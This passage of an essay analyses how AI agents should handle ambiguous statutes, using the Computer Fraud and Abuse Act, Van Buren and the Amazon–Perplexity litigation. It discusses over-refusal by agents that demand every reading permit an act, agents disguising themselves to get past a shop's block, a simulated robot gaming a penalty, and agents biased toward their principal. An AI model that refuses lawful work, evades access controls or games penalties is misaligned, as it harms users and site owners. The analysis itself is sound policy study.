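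In both cases, as *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out, asking a model for the ordinary meaning assumes that there is one correct answer. When readers are evenly divided about whether a skateboard is a vehicle, their disagreement is a fact about the word's meaning, and an agent won't learn it if its model just answers yes.

### One reader in many places

Vermeule (2003) adapted Shepsle's remark about Congress in *The Judiciary Is a They, Not an It* to warn scholars against writing about judges as if they were a single person who could adopt a method and stick to it. A widely used AI model is much closer to a single interpreter, because every copy shares its leanings.

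Nunes and colleagues adjusted the settings of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to make the models' answers vary as much as people's, but the spread was still about half as wide. Suppose that 60% of restaurant managers would turn away a guide dog under a rule against dogs. A blind customer can soon find a table elsewhere. But if every restaurant uses the same model to handle bookings, and the model sides with the majority, he may be turned away everywhere.

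Errors that many readers make independently tend to be scattered. If a thousand officials each decide one case a week and misread one in ten, about a hundred people a week get a wrong answer, but for different reasons, and some of the mistakes offset each other. If a thousand copies of one model misread a particular kind of exemption, everyone who relies on that exemption gets the same wrong answer. Running the model again provides little independent check. Using another company's model is better, but the five models that He and colleagues tested came from three developers and all leaned the same way.

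A shared error can also affect a particular group of people. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) finds that models infer which country's institutions a user has in mind partly from the language of the question, and that this inference can be wrong even when the answer is fluent and plausible. For example, Texas tenants who ask the same model about their deposits in Spanish might all get answers based on Mexican law. The paper also cites a finding that GPT-4 systematically favoured certain readings of a constitution in difficult cases instead of reflecting the range of views that lawyers hold.

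When every copy of a model reads a statute the same way, people in the same position get the same treatment, which human officials often fail to provide. A developer who discovers a misreading can also correct it in every copy at once. But an update can introduce a new misreading, so a developer could test each new version on a fixed set of statutory cases and examine every verdict that changed.

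Sunstein and Vermeule's question about how others will react applies here too. Lawyers learn what appeals to a particular judge, but that knowledge helps them little with other judges. But once a company finds a phrasing of an order that makes one copy of a model read a statute leniently, it can use that phrasing on every other copy until the developer notices.

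## What should an agent do when the readings conflict?

If an agent has a fixed policy for statutes with more than one plausible reading, a company gains little by rewording its order. Agents need such a policy for tasks like online shopping. Suppose a user in California tells an agent to reorder coffee filters through her account at a shop whose conditions of use forbid AI agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization" and obtain information from it. The agent has the user's permission but not the shop's, so it has to decide whether logging in would be a crime.

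Misreading the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can have serious consequences, since penalties range from a fine to ten years in prison. In the leading decision, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court noted that the Act's prohibition covers, at a minimum, all information on all computers that connect to the internet.

### A customer who brings an agent

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a license plate in a police database for a man who had offered him about $5,000. He used his own valid password, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under a second part of the prohibition, which covers anyone who "exceeds authorized access". The Act defines this as using authorized access to obtain information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain".

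The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three, largely because of the word "so". Justice Amy Coney Barrett read it as referring to the manner of access the statute had already mentioned, which was through a computer the person may use. On this reading, liability depends on whether an employee may open a folder, not on why he opens it. He commits no crime by opening folder Y for a bad reason if he is allowed to open it, but he does commit one by getting into folder X, which is off limits to him. The government argued that "so" also covered any restriction the employer had clearly announced. Under that reading, the same employee could lawfully open folder Y in the morning to prepare for a meeting, then commit a crime by opening it in the afternoon to help him apply to a competitor.

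For a textualist agent, this settles half of the shopping problem. The user may open her own account, and the agent doesn't exceed her access because it looks only at things she could look at herself. But the Act does not define "without authorization", and a footnote in *Van Buren* left open whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized or whether a contract can too. If contracts count, one line in the conditions of use might make access unauthorized for every customer who uses an agent.

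An intentionalist agent would look at the Act's history. Congress passed the first version in 1984, after a series of highly publicised hackings, because the laws against theft and trespass fitted these crimes badly. That version also covered people who had access to a computer but used it for "purposes to which such authorization does not extend". Congress later removed the reference to purpose, and the Supreme Court counted the removal against the government. The removal also helps the user, who is a customer with access and whose only fault is how she uses it. But it is weak evidence about AI agents, because nobody in Congress had seen one at the time.

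A purposivist agent has to choose between two descriptions of the Act's aim. Congress may have wanted to stop people breaking into computers, which a customer who logs in with her own password is not doing. Or it may have wanted to let owners decide who enters their computers, in which case she and her agent are defeating that aim. The Act's definitions of damage and loss favour the first description because they deal with technological harm to data and systems. However, the text of a similar California statute states a broader aim of greater protection against "unauthorized access" as well as against tampering and damage. Even a textualist agent could rely on that aim when reading the state law.

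### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over such purchases in November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that shops on the user's instructions. It sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions for the next step. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store, and it repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to use a "user-agent string", a label that would have shown Amazon that an agent was active.

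In March 2026 a trial judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), she found that Amazon had not authorized the access, regardless of any permission its customers had given.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted her order on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) started from the text. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and he regarded the assistant as a tool. Since Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's, he concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. He then made a purposivist argument, that holding Perplexity liable would take the Act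 far from its purpose of preventing hacking, and an intentionalist one, that Congress was unlikely to have wanted to expose ordinary customers to prosecution for shopping this way. The intentionalist argument is a guess about a question no legislator had considered, like asking what the council of 1958 would have thought of delivery robots.

The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents may enter online platforms for their users, but the ruling is narrower than that. The judges had to decide only whether Amazon was likely to win. Because Amazon failed on the question of who accessed its computers, they never decided whether the access was "without authorization". Smith also allowed that different evidence might show that Perplexity controls the assistant closely enough to count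 as the one accessing Amazon's computers. He added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon has since tried both routes. The Ninth Circuit refused in September to change the ruling (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon had also just begun to block Muse, Meta's assistant. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had agreed to. On 1 December, the trial court dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

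The August ruling helps Perplexity more than it helps the user with the coffee filters. If she is the one who enters the shop's computers, the question is whether she is authorized. She has a good argument that she is, because the shop gave her an account and hasn't blocked her access to it. Her position gets worse once the shop objects to her directly. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to have messages sent through Facebook after Facebook had told it in writing to stop, even though the users had agreed. A customer who has read Amazon's notice is in a somewhat similar position, except that the account is hers. If her agent then disguises itself to get past a technical block, she can no longer say that access was open to both of them.

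So the text, the history and the narrower account of the purpose all favour logging in, at least until the shop blocks the agent. The remaining doubt comes from the broader account of the purpose and from the possibility that a contract can make access unauthorised.

### Four policies for a doubtful statute

Letting an agent act whenever at least one reading permits the action is risky, because a capable model can nearly always produce such a reading. In the tax experiment, for example, Claude 4 called more than half of the unworkable schemes viable. A lawyer defending a client argues this way without doing harm because a judge also hears the other side, but when an agent decides alone, nobody presents the opposing case.

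An agent could instead act only if all the readings permit the action. But each theory wrongly forbids some lawful actions, and this agent would refuse all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three theories wrongly forbids one lawful request in twenty, independently of the others. The agent would then refuse about one lawful request in seven. Anyone who can make a restrictive reading sound plausible could also block the agent, including a shop that doesn't want its customers to compare prices.

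Following the most probable reading can mean following the theory a court is most likely to use or the result it is most likely to reach. Suppose a court would follow the text with probability 0.4, the intention with probability 0.3, and the purpose with probability 0.3. If the text permits the act and the other two forbid it, the most probable theory permits the act, but the court would forbid it with probability 0.6. An agent should therefore go by the most probable result. Even then, it would ignore the stakes, because it would treat a 49% chance that an order for coffee filters is illegal the same as a 49% chance that a shipment of poison is.

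The fourth policy weighs how bad each possible error would be. The agent first estimates the probability that the action is illegal by forecasting how the court would rule. The numbers in this table are invented, on the assumption that a judge who read the Act by its purpose would probably adopt the broader account of that purpose, which Smith did not.

| Reading | Chance that the court adopts it | Chance that it makes the act illegal | Product |
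|---|---|---|---|
| Textual | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Intentional | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Purposive | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.36 |

Call the probability of illegality *p*, the cost of a violation *V* and the cost of a wrongful refusal *R*. If the agent acts, it expects to lose *pV*. If it refuses, it expects to lose (1 − *p*)*R*. It should therefore refuse when

*p* > *R* / (*V* + *R*)

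If a violation is three times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the agent should refuse when the probability of a violation is above 1/4. At 0.36 it refuses, because the expected harm is equal to 1.08 wrongful refusals if it acts and 0.64 if it refuses. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2 and the agent places the order.

With the same numbers, an agent that needs only one reading to permit the purchase would act, since the textual and intentional readings both probably permit it. An agent that needs all three readings to permit it would refuse. An agent that follows the most probable result would act, regardless of the consequences.

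The calculation is simple but easy to get wrong, because a single guess about one kind of judge can decide the result. If a purposive judge would probably take the narrower view, so that 0.7 becomes 0.3, the total falls to 0.24 and the agent acts even at three to one. The ratio of harms matters just as much, and the principal should not set it, because a refusal harms her while a violation usually harms somebody else. A developer or a legislature could set it in advance for each kind of law, with a low ratio for disputes about a shop's conditions and a very high one for laws about poison.

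### Does this put a price on breaking the law?

The simulated robot arm that was penalized for entering a forbidden cell still entered it whenever the goal was valuable enough to outweigh the penalty. An agent that acts at a 24% risk of illegality and refuses at 26% might seem to treat the law the same way, as a penalty to weigh against its goal.

The usual reply is that this agent is uncertain about what the law forbids, not about whether to obey it. The formula above partly supports this reply. A henchman acts when the benefit of the act exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it, and counts that benefit whether or not the act is legal. In the formula, the value of the task appears only in *R*, the loss from refusing a lawful act, which the agent multiplies by the chance that the act is lawful. If the agent is certain that the act is illegal, that chance is zero, and no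 benefit can make it act. The robot arm's case did not involve this kind of uncertainty, because the arm knew that the cell was closed.

But an agent is almost never certain about the law. Suppose a principal persuades it that refusing would be a hundred times worse than a violation. Its threshold for refusing then rises to about 0.99, so it will do something it believes is 98% likely to be a crime. A developer can prevent this by putting a ceiling on the threshold, so that the agent refuses whenever illegality is more likely than not, however much the principal stands to lose. Real emergencies don't require a higher ceiling, because many legal systems have a defence of necessity. The agent should count that defence when it estimates how likely the act is to be illegal, and not count the emergency again as a reason to run a greater risk.

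The reply also fails when an agent makes many decisions. An agent that goes ahead on a thousand unrelated questions, each with a 20% chance of illegality, will break the law about two hundred times. Its developer can be nearly certain about that total even though the agent is uncertain about each act. An agent that wants to act can also keep its estimate of illegality low by not looking for cases that would raise it, so the developer has to require a proper search before the agent weighs anything.

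Tolerating more legal risk over coffee filters than over a police search is consistent with *Law-Following AI*, which calls for rigorous compliance especially where the stakes are high. Some tolerance is hard to avoid, since an agent that took no legal risk could hardly publish a restaurant review. But an agent should not do something it believes to be illegal, even if the harm is small and nobody is likely to complain.

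American tax law suggests one further condition. A taxpayer whose position turns out to be wrong can often avoid a penalty if the position had substantial authority. If it had only a reasonable basis, she generally must also have disclosed it on her return to avoid the penalty. An agent could follow a similar rule and take legal risks only when it discloses them. For the shopping agent, this means sending the label that Perplexity left out. The shop can then object, block the agent or do nothing. If it does nothing, the agent has some evidence that the shop does not mind.

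One drawback of agents identifying themselves is that a shop can then shut them all out, including those that would only have found the customer a lower price. Perplexity presents its dispute with Amazon as a fight for users' right to choose their own AI. That may be a good reason for a legislature to create such a right, but an agent has little reason to act as if it already existed.

### Asking a human

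An agent that cannot decide could stop and ask somebody, most obviously its principal, who is available and knows facts such as whether the account is hers and whether the shop has written to her. But she can waive only her own legal protections, so her approval cannot make an otherwise illegal act legal when the law protects someone else. She can let the agent read her order history, because the privacy at stake is her own. The Act also protects the owners of computers, however, and she cannot consent for them, just as a tenant cannot give a friend permission to use a neighbour's garage. Chesney's order rested on this point, and the Ninth Circuit did not reject it.

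The user's approval may itself be a further offence. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* describes the airline Ryanair's suit against the travel company Booking Holdings, in which the court held that anyone who directs or induces another to violate the Act may also be liable. The user may also lose her account, since Amazon suspended customers over Comet before changing its mind. The agent should therefore tell her about these risks before she confirms the order.

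The agent should ask the shop for permission, because the shop's consent would remove the doubt entirely. The shop's conditions of use often answer the question already. For what the law requires, the agent needs a lawyer. A lawyer's opinion is not permission, but it should inform the agent's estimate of what the law requires, and it is better evidence if the principal is not paying the lawyer.

Suppose, using the invented numbers, that the act has a 0.36 chance of being illegal and that breaking the law is three times as bad as refusing wrongly. Without advice, the agent's best choice is to refuse, with an expected loss of 0.64 (a wrongful refusal counts as 1). Now suppose a lawyer gives the right answer nine times in ten, whether the act is legal or not. An agent that follows the advice will sometimes break the law (0.36 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.108) and sometimes refuse wrongly (0.64 × 0.1 × 1 =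 0.064), for a total expected loss of about 0.17. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the fee and the delay together are less than about 0.47 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

Asking a lawyer about a packet of coffee filters would cost far more than the filters. But the developer can ask a lawyer once whether customers may send agents into shops that forbid them, then give every copy of the agent the answer to use until a court or legislature changes it. The ambulance dispatcher cannot wait for an answer, so somebody has to settle its questions before the call comes in. Agents can also ask too often, since people who get twenty requests a day soon approve them without reading them.

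Sometimes the agent can avoid choosing between the readings. It could find the right filters and leave the user to log in and place the order, or it could buy them from a shop that allows agents. When either option is available, less is lost by refusing, so the agent should refuse more readily.

### Does lenity help an agent that nobody can punish?

Smith also relied on lenity, the canon that favours the accused when a criminal statute is ambiguous, although Amazon had brought a civil suit. He reasoned that the Act is mainly a criminal statute and that its words must mean the same thing in criminal and civil cases. He also noted that lenity applies only where a statute is "truly ambiguous".

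Lawyers usually justify lenity by saying that people deserve fair warning before the state punishes them, and that legislatures, not courts, should create crimes. No one can imprison an agent, so the fair-warning argument does not apply to it. If a legislature placed duties directly on agents, with no punishment attached, a court would have little reason to read those duties leniently.

In the shopping case, though, the user is the person at risk. If a court would apply lenity and resolve the doubt in her favour, her access is lawful and the agent has no reason to refuse. An agent that leaves lenity out of its forecast will therefore overestimate the chance of illegality. But if the answer is still doubtful after the forecast, the agent may not then use lenity to give itself permission. That would count the rule twice and turn a protection for defendants into a policy of acting on any permissive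 reading. A judge also applies lenity only after both sides have tried every other way to resolve the doubt, while an agent may think a statute ambiguous because it has not read enough.

The argument about who creates crimes applies to agents too, even though an agent's refusal sends no one to prison. In *Van Buren*, the Court worried that the government's reading would attach criminal penalties to a "breathtaking amount" of everyday computer use, such as sending a personal email from work against an employer's policy. Smith worried about turning ordinary customers into criminals. If every agent adopted the strictest reading of the Act, a shop could write a sentence into its conditions and have millions of agents enforce it as if Congress had made it a crime to break it. This is a reason to count a wrongful refusal as a real harm, but it doesn't justify presuming that doubtful conduct is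 legal.

### Letting purpose add caution but not excuses

A developer who wants a rule with fewer invented numbers could let a statute's purpose make the agent more careful, but never excuse it for breaking clear text. This addresses a problem with purposive reading described earlier, that principals complain about refusals but keep quiet about violations that helped them.

The rule needs a definition of caution. If caution meant refusal, the agent would refuse whenever anyone could describe a purpose broadly enough, and the user would never get her filters. The rule works better if the agent exercises caution by asking the right person, identifying itself or choosing a safer route, and refuses only when the purpose is plain and the act would clearly defeat it.

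Here is how the rule would handle some of the cases so far.

| Case | Text | Purpose | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping through the user's account | Probably permits it | Disputed | Identifies itself, warns the user, and stops if the shop blocks it |
| One driver, ten hours a day with each of two related companies | May permit it | Clearly against it | Refuses the schedule |
| Telling the crew to throw undersized fish overboard during an investigation | Forbids it | Disputed | Refuses |
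| An ambulance in a park that bans all vehicles | Forbids it | In favour of it | Refuses, unless another law makes an exception |

The first three results seem right, and an auditor could check them without agreeing with the agent about which philosophy a court would probably follow. The auditor would look for the words that forbade the act. If the agent had acted despite them, the auditor would not need to consider the legislature's purpose any further.

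The ambulance case shows the rule's drawback. The guide dog at the restaurant would also have to wait outside, if no other law let it in, and the English rector would have stayed in England. Many of these refusals would protect nobody. A legislature can prevent some of them with a general exception for emergencies, but it has to think of that beforehand. Otherwise, the agent can pass the decision to a human dispatcher, who may break the law and answer for it afterwards. Her approval does not make the drive lawful, so she has to give the order to the driver herself, which delays help for the patient.

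The rule also depends heavily on the word "clear". An agent under pressure to please its principal will be inclined to find the text unclear, because it can then use purpose to help decide the case. The developer could have a second model that has not seen the order judge whether the text is clear. This would catch bias towards the principal, but two models with the same leanings might make the same mistake.

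In some countries the rule would also conflict with the law of interpretation. Australia's section 15AA favours the reading that best serves the statute's purpose, even when it is more lenient. An Australian agent that used purpose only to add caution would therefore refuse some things that Australian courts would find lawful. Its developer could defend the extra caution as a safety margin, but should not describe it as obedience to Australian law.
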